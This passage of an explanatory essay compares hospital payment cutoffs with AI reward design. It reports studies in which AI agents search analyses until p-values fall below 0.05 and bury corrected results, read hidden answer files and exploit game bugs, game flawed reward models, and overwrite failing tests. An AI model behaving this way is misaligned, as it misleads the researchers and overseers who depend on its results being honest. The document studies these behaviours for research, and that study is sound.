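Insurers, meanwhile, are using automated payment cuts to make it harder again for hospitals to collect for added codes. After each cut, a hospital has to spend money on an appeal before it can collect, which gives it a reason to automate its appeals too. Whaley calls this an "administrative arms race" and notes that the tools are expensive for both sides and do nothing for patients' care.

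## Experiments on AI models: reward shape and behaviour at cutoffs

People still decide which of the software's suggestions go on a hospital bill, but in many experiments an AI model makes every choice itself and researchers score the result. The model often raises its score without doing the work when it has a way to do so.

Such gaming is well documented, but it differs from bunching at a cutoff, which shows up only in the distribution of many results. A coding model can game the measure by overwriting a failing test, which takes its score straight from failure to full marks. A histogram of its scores would then show nothing unusual near the pass mark.

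### Searching for a significant result

Statistical research has a cutoff that works much like a payment cutoff. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or lower. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) tested how coding agents, which are language models that can open files and write and run programs, behave around this cutoff.

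They simulated 100 trials of an imaginary job-support programme, each with 2,000 participants. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, at six and twelve months. The programme had no effect on any of them. The prompt asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" and left the agent to choose the outcome, the group of participants and the details of the regression. An analyst who fixed one test in advance would get a significant result about 5 percent of the time. The agents got one far more often:

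| Agent | Share of datasets with a significant result |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

If the 18 outcome measures were unrelated, an agent that tested each one once and reported the best result would succeed in about 60 percent of datasets (1 − 0.95¹⁸). The measures here are related, so it would succeed less often. The last three agents must therefore have searched further, for example by trying subgroups or different control variables.

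Every agent except GPT-6-Luna usually disclosed the search. In reports of significant results, these agents counted a median of 312 to 378 tests and adjusted the p-value for them. But no agent ever returned the adjusted p-value as the headline finding, and only 7 to 25 percent of these reports, depending on the agent, gave it in their opening lines.

Gunsilius and colleagues measured how much an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result by restoring the agent's starting files and rerunning it on random parts of the data. GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis again 10.1 percent of the time when that analysis gave an equally low p-value, and 0.31 percent when it did not.

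Some false findings come from mistakes rather than gaming. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) examined agents that answered "yes" to a research question when the data contained no effect. Some had tried several models and relied on the most significant one. Others misunderstood significance and took a high p-value as strong evidence.

An agent can also change its conclusion without changing its estimates. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) told agents to choose, among defensible approaches, the result that best fitted the hypothesis. For Claude Code, the share of estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicted, rose only from 18.7 to 26.0 percent, which is within the margin of error. The instruction mainly affected the verdicts. In one run, the agent loosened its own threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10. This resembles a reporting response, since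 the label changes while the evidence stays much the same.

### Whether results bunch at 0.05

A jump in reported p-values at 0.05 means that the cutoff itself affects what the agent reports. Selecting favourable results does not by itself produce this bunching. An agent that always reported its smallest p-value would push results towards zero, but without a jump at 0.05.

In a second experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues found that the p-values GPT-6-Luna reported bunched clearly just below 0.05. They gave the agent data from a 1994 study by David Card and Alan Krueger, which compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They asked for the most statistically compelling finding that the agent could justify, then repeated the task on 3,000 random samples of 150 restaurants. Most of the bunching came from runs in which the agent had searched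 for an alternative to its original analysis, including a different measure of employment.

The agent could reasonably count workers or full-time equivalents, include or exclude managers, and adjust or not adjust for differences between restaurant chains. It chose each option at least twice as often, and in one case 12.6 times as often, when that option gave the lowest p-value. It also favoured one measure of employment, using it 39 percent of the time even when another would have given a more significant result. An AI reviewer judged 98.5 percent of the analyses methodologically sound. The agent could cross the cutoff without doing anything an auditor would reject, as a doctor can when choosing between two defensible diagnoses.

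The bunching is convincing but comes from one agent and one dataset. The samples overlapped heavily, so they are not 3,000 independent tests. The researchers deliberately included extra samples in which the original analysis gave a p-value below about 0.025, but this can't explain a pile-up at 0.05. The agent was not being trained during the experiment, so no reward depended on its answer. Its response to 0.05 must have come from the request and what it had already learned about research.

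For a stronger experiment, researchers could vary the cutoff, telling some copies of an agent that a journal requires a p-value below 0.01 and others that it requires one below 0.10, while giving them all the same data. If the spike moved with the cutoff, as discharges from American long-term hospitals moved with the payment date, the cutoff would be the cause.

The usual statistical check, a caliper test, compares the number of results in a narrow band on either side of the cutoff, as researchers did with German birth weights. With 100 results in the band and no bunching, a split of 70 to 30 or more uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The test needs many results near the cutoff. An AI agent can produce thousands of results, but human research may not produce enough. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026), for example, had only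 three estimates in the standard band.

The same approach would work for medical billing. Researchers could write several thousand patient charts that differ only in one laboratory value, ask a model to code them, and mention the price of a complication in half the runs. They would plot the share of charts coded as having a complication against the laboratory value, separately for runs with and without the price. Because they wrote the charts, they would know which codes were justified.

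Researchers could train two copies of a model, one with a penalty for exceeding a length limit and one without, and compare the lengths of their answers. Because a model's answers vary in length, theory predicts that the penalty will produce a hump in the distribution of lengths some way below the limit, rather than a spike at the limit.

### Why continuous scores can mislead

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the reward models that developers use to score open-ended answers. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, they found that training on stepped scores led to less reward hacking than training on continuous ones. This differs from what one might expect from the hospital record, where cutoffs look like the main danger.

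A reward model can give different scores to equally good answers. One test question asked for a 2019 Wimbledon winner. Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah both won titles that year, but Skywork V1, a leading reward model, gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. Jack Sock, who did not win that year, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

Even a reward model that never makes that mistake can have the same weakness. Suppose that answers fall into distinct levels of quality, u = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the reward model scores them as

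r = s × u + d + noise

Here s is the gap in score between neighbouring levels, d is a constant, and the noise is equally likely to take any value between −s/2 and s/2. The noise is too small to lift a worse answer above a better one, so the reward model ranks every unequal pair correctly. But the noise also gives equally good answers different scores. If scores that differ by less than a fraction ε of s count as tied, two equally good answers tie with probability ε(2 − ε). With ε = 0.1, 19 percent of equal pairs tie, and the model ranks one answer above the other in the remaining 81 percent.

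In a real reward model, this "noise" is a consistent preference for features such as tone or wording, so a model in training can learn to exploit it. If a group of answers to the same question are all equally correct, a pass-or-fail reward gives each one the group's average score, so the model learns nothing from them. A continuous reward gives them slightly different scores, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Common algorithms also rescale the scores within each group, so even small differences can have a large effect.

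### Turning scores into steps

Viswanathan and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping answers whose scores are too close to tell apart:

1. Score each answer four times, each time switching off a random 2 percent of the reward model's internal units. The spread of the scores indicates how uncertain the reward model is.
2. For each pair of answers, calculate the probability that their true scores differ by less than a chosen amount.
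3. Put answers in the same group only if this probability is high enough for every pair in the group.
4. Rank the groups by average score and use the rank as the reward.

For Skywork V1, two answers could share a reward only if there was at least an 80 percent chance that their true scores were within 10 points of each other. Suppose two answers' scores differ by 4 points and each has a standard deviation of 3. The chance is then about 92 percent, so they can share a reward. If the scores differ by 8 points, the chance is about 68 percent and they go into separate groups.

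The researchers tested four reward models on a benchmark where some questions have several correct answers:

| Reward model | Better answer scores higher: continuous | Stepped | Equal answers tie: continuous | Stepped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

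Grouping scores into steps produced more ties between equally good answers but lost some real differences in quality, especially with GRM and ArmoRM. The average of the two measures improved for every reward model. But stepped scores did much worse on the benchmark's own accuracy measure, because even one wrong answer in the same group as a right one counts as a failure. Training a model on each kind of score gives better evidence.

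### Whether steps reduced reward hacking

In one experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues deliberately gave a reward model a flaw, a preference for hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". Most of its training examples favoured answers that followed precise instructions. The other 10 or 20 percent compared two answers that were equally right or equally wrong and favoured the one with more hedging words. The researchers then used this reward model to train a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

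With continuous scores, the language model first got better at following instructions, then got worse as training continued. In the 20 percent version, it also filled its answers with hedges. It first said the answer to a riddle was most likely a casino, but later gave a rambling reply that repeatedly used "possibly". With stepped scores, it hedged a little but kept its ability to follow instructions, and it settled on a casino as its answer to the riddle. Simply cutting off extreme scores worked well in the 10 percent version but failed disastrously in the 20 percent one.

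This is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the researchers planted the flaw themselves and could watch the model exploit it. It is weaker evidence of how much steps help with ordinary reward models. To measure that, the researchers trained the same language model with each of the four real reward models, using two strengths of a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, and tested it on instructions and two sets of mathematics problems. Stepped scores did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and there was no clear difference in the other 14.

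The researchers report no significant losses, but with three runs per condition, the margin of error is so wide that even a serious failure may not be statistically significant. On the harder mathematics problems with the stronger penalty, the average score under Skywork V2 fell from 51.6 with continuous scores to 33.4 with stepped ones, because one run collapsed. Grouping the scores also lengthened training by about 15 percent. All the experiments used one language model and one training algorithm. The results give good reason to try steps where a reward model is easy to exploit, but they don't show that steps are always safe.

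### When a step becomes a notch

These findings are compatible with the theory of notches. A continuous reward increases with every small rise in the measured score, which is useful only if small rises reflect real improvement. A stepped reward doesn't change until the score reaches the next cutoff, just as a hospital is paid no more for a slightly sicker patient within the same DRG.

Viswanathan and colleagues show that if a reward threshold runs through the middle of a group of equally good answers, half of all pairs in the group will receive different rewards. The German payment cutoff at 1,500 grams creates a similar problem, because babies just above and below it need nearly the same care. The theory behind stepped scores avoids this problem by assuming that good and bad answers form separate groups, so a threshold can go between them. Birth weights have no such gap, and essay quality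 may not either.

The position of the threshold therefore matters more than having one. When the researchers split each set of answers at the median score, the average of their two measures was worse than with continuous scores for all four reward models. Their own method computes new groups for each set of answers, so a model in training has no fixed number to aim at, unlike a midwife who knows the cutoff is 1,500 grams.

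Rewarding scores in steps also gives little protection against a trick that raises the score enough to reach a higher step. For example, a program that passes its tests by copying the expected output gets the full reward, however few steps there are.

### What training on a flawed score does

A test of gaming needs two scores, one that the AI model can see and another that measures how well it did what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used small board games with both scores in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. DeepMind researchers had designed the games in 2017 to study AI safety. Çağatan and Zhao turned them into text for language models and did not tell the models the aim of each game.

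In one game, a shortcut runs through a forbidden square, but the model loses points for using it only when a supervisor is present. In another, a boat earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction, and the designers want it to complete laps. It can also collect points by stepping back and forth over a single arrow. The table shows average scores for models with no practice at these games and approximate scores for smaller models after reinforcement learning on them:

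| Game and model | Visible score | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor game, GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Supervisor game, 14-billion-parameter model after training | 40 | 25 |
| Boat game, GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat game, Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Boat game, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models after training | 22 | 0 |

The first gap looks more like ignorance of the rule than a deliberate attempt to evade it. Models that had not been trained on the game took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, and they had no instructions saying that the square was forbidden. Their visible scores were higher in the supervisor's absence because nobody deducted points.

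Before training, the smaller models scored near the bottom on both the visible and hidden measures and showed no such gap. Training raised their visible scores much more than their hidden ones. Some of that gap comes from learning to play, since a model that scores almost nothing can't show much of one. But in the boat game, training raised the visible score to about 22 while the hidden score stayed near zero.

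A model had to complete laps to get the highest possible visible score, about 50. The trained models first found a lower-scoring strategy, moving the boat back and forth, and the algorithm kept reinforcing it because no attempt in the group did better. Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit for individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their past moves and rewarding varied output, but none of these solved the problem. In theory, a system that learns in small steps can get stuck in this way.

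Training can also change whose wishes a model follows. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run without safety training. Each version was taught that its grader rewarded one behaviour while its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run were more likely to choose the behaviour the grader rewarded. Because all the versions came from the same run, differences between companies or model designs can't explain the trend, but a single run can't show how common it is.

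A model that has learned to please graders in general might respond to a cutoff it never met in training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical theory of how traits like this spread. The theory predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. The intuition is that working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all of these settings, not just one. Experiments still have to establish how strong the effect is.

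### How effort and rules affect cheating

The economic idea of friction suggests that models should cheat less when cheating takes more effort. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting opportunities to cheat in text games. The model plays a game such as Wordle, in which it has to guess a secret word, and has access to a simulated computer that contains a file with the answer. The software records whether the model opens the file.

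The researchers varied how hard the file was to reach. At the easiest level, the instructions gave the file's location. At the next, the model had to list the files in its own folder to find it. At higher levels, the researchers put the file in subfolders among decoys, and at the hardest they encrypted it and stored the key elsewhere. They ran each of five models 30 times per level. Cheating fell as the file became harder to reach, and the rates for two models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, dropped from 100 percent at the easiest level to zero at every other level.

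Extra effort is unlikely to explain that sudden drop, because listing the files takes one short command. Telling a model where a file is may also seem like permission to read it. At the second level, the model has to look for the file, which makes reading it look more like cheating. The other three models' gradual decline over the harder levels is better evidence of friction.

Making the game itself harder had the opposite effect. The researchers cut the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, added disks to the Tower of Hanoi and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. In most cases, models cheated more as winning honestly became harder. A cost-benefit account predicts this, because cheating gains a model little when it would have won anyway.

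All five models cheated less when the prompt told them to follow the rules, and less still when it explicitly forbade hacks, but some cheating remained. Pressure to win made little difference. Claude and Gemini even cheated less when the prompt threatened to replace them if they lost.

In a separate test, three models each played series of ten games and could remember the earlier games in a series. They often played several games before finding the answer file, but a model that had opened it once almost always did so again. Roth and colleagues call this behaviour "addictive". A simpler explanation is that a model only has to find the file once, and after that cheating takes almost no effort. Similarly, a hospital that has trained its staff to find complications can keep finding them with little extra effort.

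How often a model cheated also depended heavily on the type of cheating. In a wider test of 12 models on 21 games, the researchers measured the share of three-game series in which a model cheated at least once. These are five of the models:

| Model | Read the answer file | Used a bug in the game | Read opponent's instructions | Changed opponent's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
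| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |
| Average of all 12 | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% |

A model that leaves the answer file alone may still exploit a bug, so its behaviour on one test is little guide to its behaviour on another. The counts also include some innocent cases, since a model may open a file while exploring or trigger a bug by accident. But in some written reasoning, models described an action as cheating and then took it. In one Wordle game, Gemini decided not to use a bug because that would break the rules, then looked for where the computer stored the secret word. Students in the birth-weight experiment similarly switched from detectable lies to safe ones.

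### How trained models differ from hospitals

In the boat game, trial and error left the trained models stuck on a single arrow. A hospital manager who cared only about points and could see the rules would have switched to laps. But after training, a capable model can plan much as the manager would. Models in the Wordle experiments read the game's source code, found a flaw and worked out how to use it within a single game. Developers therefore need to expect trial and error during training and deliberate planning once a model is in use, and a test for one may not detect the other.

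Hospitals and their staff also differ from one another. In Germany, some midwives shifted birth weights and others did not, which limited the total response. Copies of an AI model share the same parameters, so a behaviour in one is likely to appear in all. They don't behave identically, because their output is partly random. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran GPT-6-Luna 20 times on the same full set of survey data about immigration and welfare, 13 runs led with the same analysis. Still, if millions of people use one model, its behaviour affects far more people than that of any hospital chain.

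Those habits can also disappear from one model release to the next, whereas American long-term hospitals took years to sharpen their response to the payment cutoff. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents political personas and found that the agents' conclusions about immigration shifted to match. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used in the original study. Among agents whose work passed review, 13 of 18 with an anti-immigration persona and 9 of 19 with a pro-immigration persona found significant effects that fitted their persona. None did with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna.

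Researchers can reset an AI agent and run it again on altered data, but they cannot rerun a patient's hospital stay under a different payment rule. Gunsilius and colleagues used reruns of the agent to correct GPT-6-Luna's p-values, which reduced its false findings from 98 to 5.1 percent. But the corrected test missed more real effects than a single test fixed in advance. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect 49.5 percent of the time, compared with 78.8 percent for the single test.

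Hospital staff have scruples that don't come from payment rules, whereas an AI model's restraint comes only from its training, including anything it picked up from human writing, and from any rules in its instructions. That restraint can be real but inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported a significant effect in 74 percent of the simulated trials, which had no true effect. On the minimum-wage data, however, it showed no tendency to favour significant results, and in one run it explained that choosing the smallest p-value from about 30 would overstate the evidence. It sometimes recognised the famous study, but disguising the data barely changed its behaviour.

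## Payment reforms that removed or moved a cutoff, and lessons for reward design

Economists can simulate how hospitals would respond to different payment rules, and governments sometimes actually change the rules. When a reform removes a jump in payment at a cutoff, the cluster of cases near that cutoff generally disappears. Providers then respond to whatever the new rule rewards, which can be just as costly.

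### Simulating a payment rule that nobody has tried

Discharge records show behaviour only under the rules of the time. To predict behaviour under another rule, economists describe the hospital's decision in a formula with unknown numbers, such as how much weight the hospital gives to money. They choose the numbers that best reproduce the real discharges, then change the prices in the formula and recalculate the hospital's decisions.

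In the model that Eliason and colleagues built for long-term hospitals, keeping a patient on day t is worth

λₜ + α × pₜ

Here pₜ is the payment that the day brings in, and α is the weight the hospital gives to money. λₜ covers everything else that changes with time in hospital, including the cost of care and the benefit to the patient. The chance of discharge today is

1 / (1 + e^V)

where V is the expected value of still having the patient tomorrow, counting all the days that might follow. The calculation starts from a distant final day and works backwards, because a patient's value today depends on what the hospital will do later.

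α and λₜ can be estimated separately because only the payment jumps at the cutoff. The estimates imply that a $30,000 gain from waiting until tomorrow to discharge a patient cuts the odds of discharge today by a factor of about 11 at a stand-alone for-profit hospital and about 6 at a stand-alone non-profit.

Einav and colleagues instead simulated patients whose hidden level of health drifts from day to day, and used death rates to infer how health is distributed. In the simulation, the hospital sends healthier patients home or to a nursing facility and sicker ones back to an ordinary hospital. The researchers chose 19 parameters so that the simulated daily discharges and deaths would match the real ones under both the old daily payment and the later schedule with the jump.

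### What the simulated contracts achieved

Eliason and colleagues tried three replacements for the actual rule. Their results cover the nine most common diagnoses, for patients who went home or to a nursing facility:

| | Actual rule | Payment unrelated to length of stay | Proposed daily formula | Cost plus 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average stay (days) | 27.6 | 19.4 | 26.4 | 32.4 |
| Patients leaving before the cutoff | 21% | 62% | 33% | 21% |
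| Average payment | $40,130 | $25,350 | $38,900 | $45,700 |
| Average cost to the hospital | $37,100 | $25,350 | $35,390 | $43,500 |

In the simulation, when an extra day brings in no money, stays shorten by about eight days and Medicare saves $558 million a year. About four-fifths of that saving comes from care that hospitals no longer provide. The rest comes from removing the hospitals' profit margin, since the simulation pays them exactly their estimated costs.

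Medicare's advisers proposed the daily formula to Congress in 2014. Its daily rate is the full price divided by the average stay for the diagnosis. The hospital receives double that rate on the first day, and payments stop once they add up to the full price. The formula removes the spike at the cutoff but saves only $46.4 million a year. It pays more per day before the cutoff than the actual rule does, so hospitals still have a reason to keep patients for much of that time.

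Paying cost plus 5 percent also ends the spike. But the hospital earns a small profit on every extra day, however long the stay, so the average stay grows by almost five days. The article reports a 32 percent rise in payments, which appears to be the average of each patient's percentage change. The average payment rises by about 14 percent.

Einav and colleagues looked for contracts that would save money without hurting hospitals. In all of the contracts below except the actual one, payment rises by a constant amount each day and then stops, with no jump:

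| Contract | Daily rate | Average stay (days) | Medicare payment, including later care | Hospital profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual schedule, with jump | $1,380 | 26.8 | $47,796 | $6,518 |
| Higher daily rate, same maximum | $2,145 | 24.9 | $47,877 | $8,991 |
| Same daily rate, lower maximum | $1,380 | 22.3 | $35,399 | −$407 |
| Higher daily rate, slightly lower maximum | $1,931 | 25.0 | $45,691 | $6,876 |
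| Estimated daily cost, for up to 60 days | $1,109 | 40.4 | $51,851 | −$971 |

The researchers set the fourth contract's rate so that a hospital that changed nothing would earn exactly what it earned before. A hospital that does change must therefore prefer the result. It discharges patients about two days sooner, which saves it more in costs than it loses in revenue. Medicare's total payment falls by about 4.5 percent, and the hospital's profit rises by about 5 percent (the article gives 5.1 percent in its introduction and 4.5 percent in its results section, and its table implies 5.5 percent). Both sides can gain because the old rule made hospitals spend money on keeping patients extra nights mainly to reach the cutoff.

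The second contract removes the jump by raising all the earlier payments. This is slightly too generous, because the savings from shorter stays do not quite cover the higher rate.

### Where the simulations may fail

Both models hold the supply of patients and hospitals fixed. That is a large assumption for a contract such as the lower maximum, which turns a sizable profit into a loss. Hospitals might close, admit different patients or cut staff, and neither simulation includes these responses. The fourth contract is safer because it stays close to the existing schedule and leaves hospitals no worse off.

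The models also cannot show whether a night was good for the patient. Eliason and colleagues' formula combines the cost and benefit of care in λₜ, so the results describe spending and length of stay but not welfare. The model also leaves out changes in how intensively hospitals treat patients. If Medicare set a lump sum equal to past costs, hospitals could keep patients longer now to raise the sum later.

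Each team simulated a schedule that removed the jump and raised the daily rate, and the average stay fell by 1.25 days in one model and 1.9 in the other. Because the teams used much the same Medicare records, their agreement mainly shows that the result does not depend on one team's modelling choices. A comparison with 2002, when Medicare paid on a roughly cost-plus basis, provides a stronger check. Eliason and colleagues' simulation of cost-plus payment gave discharge patterns similar to the real ones that year, even though the team had not used the 2002 data to fit the model.

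### Medicare moves the cutoff to the hospital door

Medicare has since changed its payments for short stays, which should have removed most of the jump. According to MedPAC's *Mandated report* (2019), Medicare now pays a blend of the ordinary hospital price and 120 percent of the long-term hospital's daily price, and the daily part counts for more as the stay lengthens. The cutoff is at five-sixths of the average stay, and 1.2 × 5/6 = 1, so by that point the daily payments add up to the full long-term hospital price. The hospital's own cost, which used to keep payments for short stays low, no longer sets the payment. Some of the jump remains, and MedPAC's *Long-term care hospitals payment system* (2024) still includes the five-sixths rule.

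The larger reform changed which patients qualify for the high price. From October 2015, a patient qualified only if they came from an ordinary hospital and either had spent at least three days in intensive care there or received at least 96 hours of ventilation in the long-term hospital. For anyone else, Medicare pays a "site-neutral" rate, the lower of the hospital's cost and a price based on what ordinary hospitals receive. The ordinary base rate is 85 percent lower, so the new rule also creates a payment cutoff, but at admission instead of discharge. Medicare phased in the new rate by paying half the old rate and half the new one for several years.

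Hospitals responded quickly. MedPAC reports that the share of patients meeting the criteria rose from about 55 percent in 2015 to 64 percent in 2017. Total cases fell from about 131,000 to 116,000, which implies that the number of cases that did not qualify fell from roughly 59,000 to 42,000. Spending fell from $5.3 billion to $4.5 billion over the same period. MedPAC (2022) reports that it was $3.4 billion in 2020, though the pandemic had begun by then.

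Congress wanted most of this, but staff told MedPAC's interviewers about other adjustments. One hospital designed a five-to-seven-day programme of intense treatment for patients on the lower rate, so that the payment would cover the cost, but struggled to carry it out because the patients were sicker than expected. Many hospitals refused patients who needed both a ventilator and dialysis because, although these patients qualified for the full rate, they were hard to discharge afterwards. A rule about who qualifies for payment can therefore lead hospitals to avoid some of the patients it was meant to favour.

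The criteria could also create new bunching at the third day of intensive care or the 96th hour of ventilation. A long-term hospital controls how long it ventilates a patient, but the intensive care stay is harder for it to influence because another hospital makes that decision. MedPAC had recommended requiring eight days in intensive care, which would have been much harder to reach by adding a day or so to an ordinary stay.

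*Did Site-Neutral Payment for Long-Term Care Hospitals Reduce Financial Incentives* (2025) compares the timing of discharges for patients on the blended rate and the standard rate. This comparison is useful because the two groups can be in the same building in the same week, with the same staff and discharge meetings. During the phase-in, half of the blended payment still followed the old schedule, so the spike in discharges for those patients should in theory be smaller but still present. A hospital that managed all its patients by one routine might show the same spike for both groups.

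Whole hospitals also face cutoffs. A long-term hospital must still have an average stay of more than 25 days, although site-neutral patients no longer count towards that average, according to IHA's *FY 2027 Medicare LTCH PPS FR Rule Summary*. If fewer than half of a hospital's Medicare patients qualify for the standard rate, Medicare can pay the lower price for all of them. For a hospital at 49 percent, one more qualifying patient could be worth far more than that patient's own fee.

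### Hospital closures after the reform

More than 50 long-term hospitals closed in roughly the first three years of the new payment system, and a few opened, for a net loss of about 40. The American Hospital Association's *Long-term Care Hospital Reform Principles* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the hospitals closed over ten years and that Medicare's annual spending on them is about 45 percent below its pre-reform level. The association blames the new payment system, and says spending fell by much more than the $3 billion over ten years that the Congressional Budget Office had projected.

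The details make the early closures look less alarming. MedPAC found that the hospitals that closed had filled 43 percent of their beds in their last year, compared with 64 percent at those that stayed open. Most of the closed hospitals were in areas with another long-term hospital. The industry had also begun to shrink in 2012, before the new rule took effect.

Whether patients lost anything depends on where they went instead. Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney (2023), in *Long-Term Care Hospitals*, studied areas where such hospitals opened. They found that most of the patients would otherwise have gone to much cheaper nursing facilities, and did no better in the hospitals on any outcome the researchers could measure. The American Hospital Association's *AHA-Commissioned Report Challenges Inappropriate Conclusions Regarding Long-term Care Hospitals* (2025) describes two objections to this evidence,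 that the data are over ten years old and that nursing facilities are a poor substitute. The first objection is fair, because these hospitals now treat sicker patients than they did when the data were collected.

The closures provide more direct evidence. Anica Law and colleagues at Boston University compared ordinary hospitals that had relied on a closing long-term hospital with similar hospitals that had not. According to Medical Xpress' *Study finds long-term acute care hospital closures associated with changes*, the affected hospitals sent more patients on prolonged ventilation to nursing facilities and spent less on ventilated patients, with no significant change in deaths. More of the patients on prolonged ventilation also became "do not resuscitate" cases, but nobody knows whether that reflected their wishes or a lack of places to send them. The reform was meant to keep patients on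 prolonged ventilation in long-term hospitals, but its payment cut for other patients affected them too because both groups depended on the same hospitals.

### Home health care: one therapy cutoff becomes several

Medicare's payment for care at home had a simpler cutoff. From 2000, Medicare paid agencies a set amount for each 60 days of care, and roughly $2,000 more if the patient received at least ten therapy visits. An agency that had planned nine visits could earn the extra payment by scheduling a tenth.

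In 2008 Medicare replaced its single cutoff at ten therapy visits with main cutoffs at 6, 14 and 20 visits and smaller steps between them. US Senate Finance Committee staff examined four large companies for their *Staff Report on Home Health and the Medicare Therapy Threshold* (2011). Before the change, many patients received ten visits and far fewer received nine. Afterwards the share receiving ten fell sharply, and visit counts shifted towards the new cutoffs. The staff concluded that three of the companies had encouraged therapists to aim for the most profitable numbers of visits.

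The shift from ten visits to six or 14 is strong evidence that agencies were setting the number of visits according to payment, because patients' needs did not change in January 2008 and no medical theory explains the shift. It also shows a risk of replacing one large jump in payment with several. The new schedule spread the incentive out, but it gave agencies a reason to add visits for patients who had been nowhere near the old cutoff.

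Medicare dropped therapy visits from the formula in January 2020. It now pays for 30 days at a time, according to the patient's diagnosis, ability to function and other characteristics. A cutoff remains, because an agency must make a minimum of two to six visits, depending on the type of patient, to receive the full amount. CMS cut the base rate by 4.36 percent in advance because it assumed agencies would record better-paid diagnoses and add a visit or two for some patients just below the minimum. Therapy visits fell after the change, but the pandemic began within weeks, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from the new payment rules.

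### Nursing homes: from therapy minutes to patients' conditions

Until October 2019, Medicare's daily rate for nursing-home patients depended heavily on their minutes of therapy per week. The top two payment categories began at 500 and 720 minutes. In 2016 CMS reported that about half of the patient assessments in the 500-minute category recorded between 500 and 510 minutes, and about two-thirds of those in the 720-minute category recorded between 720 and 730. If minutes in the 500-minute category had been spread evenly, about 5 percent of its assessments would have fallen between 500 and 510.

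The replacement pays according to patients' medical conditions, so a home earns nothing extra for reaching 720 minutes of therapy. Therapy now only added to a home's costs, and homes provided less of it. Rahman, White and colleagues (2022) found that therapy time for patients recovering from hip fractures fell by about 13 percent, with no detectable change in hospital readmissions or patients' ability to function. Some of the earlier therapy had probably done little for these patients. But the study covers only one condition, and a larger cut might do more harm.

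The incentive then shifted from how homes scheduled care to what they recorded about patients. CMS had designed the new system to cost the same as the old one, but payments were higher, so it later cut rates by 4.6 percent. Part of the excess came from homes recording more conditions that raise the rate, such as depression and trouble swallowing. Homes previously had little financial reason to record these conditions, so more complete recording and upcoding are both plausible explanations, as with hospitals' severity tiers.

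The reform also changed which patients were profitable to admit. In *Incentives for Access*, Amaravadi, Prusynski and colleagues (2025) expected more admissions of people with cancer, because the rate now reflected medical complexity instead of the volume of services. Such an increase would be welcome, since the old rule gave facilities little financial reason to admit very ill people who could not manage 12 hours of therapy a week.

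### Linear pay and its limits

*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, 1987) gives a theoretical case for avoiding cutoffs. It models an agent who works over a long period and can observe their own progress. If the agent earns a bonus for reaching a target, they work very hard when they are just short of it and stop trying once they have passed it or have no hope of reaching it. A linear contract pays the same for each unit of progress at any time, so the agent gains nothing by adjusting their effort to the running total. Under the paper's assumptions, a linear contract is the best one available.

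In the standard simple version, a worker chooses effort a, which costs c·a²/2 and produces a result of a plus random noise with variance σ². The employer pays a fixed sum plus b for each unit of the result. The worker chooses a = b/c, and the best rate is

b = 1 / (1 + r·c·σ²)

where r is the worker's dislike of risk and each unit is worth 1 to the employer. If the noise is large, b should be small, because a high rate mostly exposes the worker to luck. An AI training algorithm that maximises average reward has no such dislike, so r is zero and this reason for weak incentives disappears.

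In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmström and Milgrom studied work with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. A strong reward for one part of such a job can be worse than no reward at all. Suppose a nurse has ten hours to divide between giving therapy and watching for complications, and the patient's benefit is the hours of one multiplied by the hours of the other. An even split gives a benefit of 5 × 5 = 25. If the employer pays by the hour of therapy, the nurse earns most by giving ten hours of it, and the benefit is 10 × 0 = 0. A fixed wage would be better if the nurse is then willing to divide the time sensibly.

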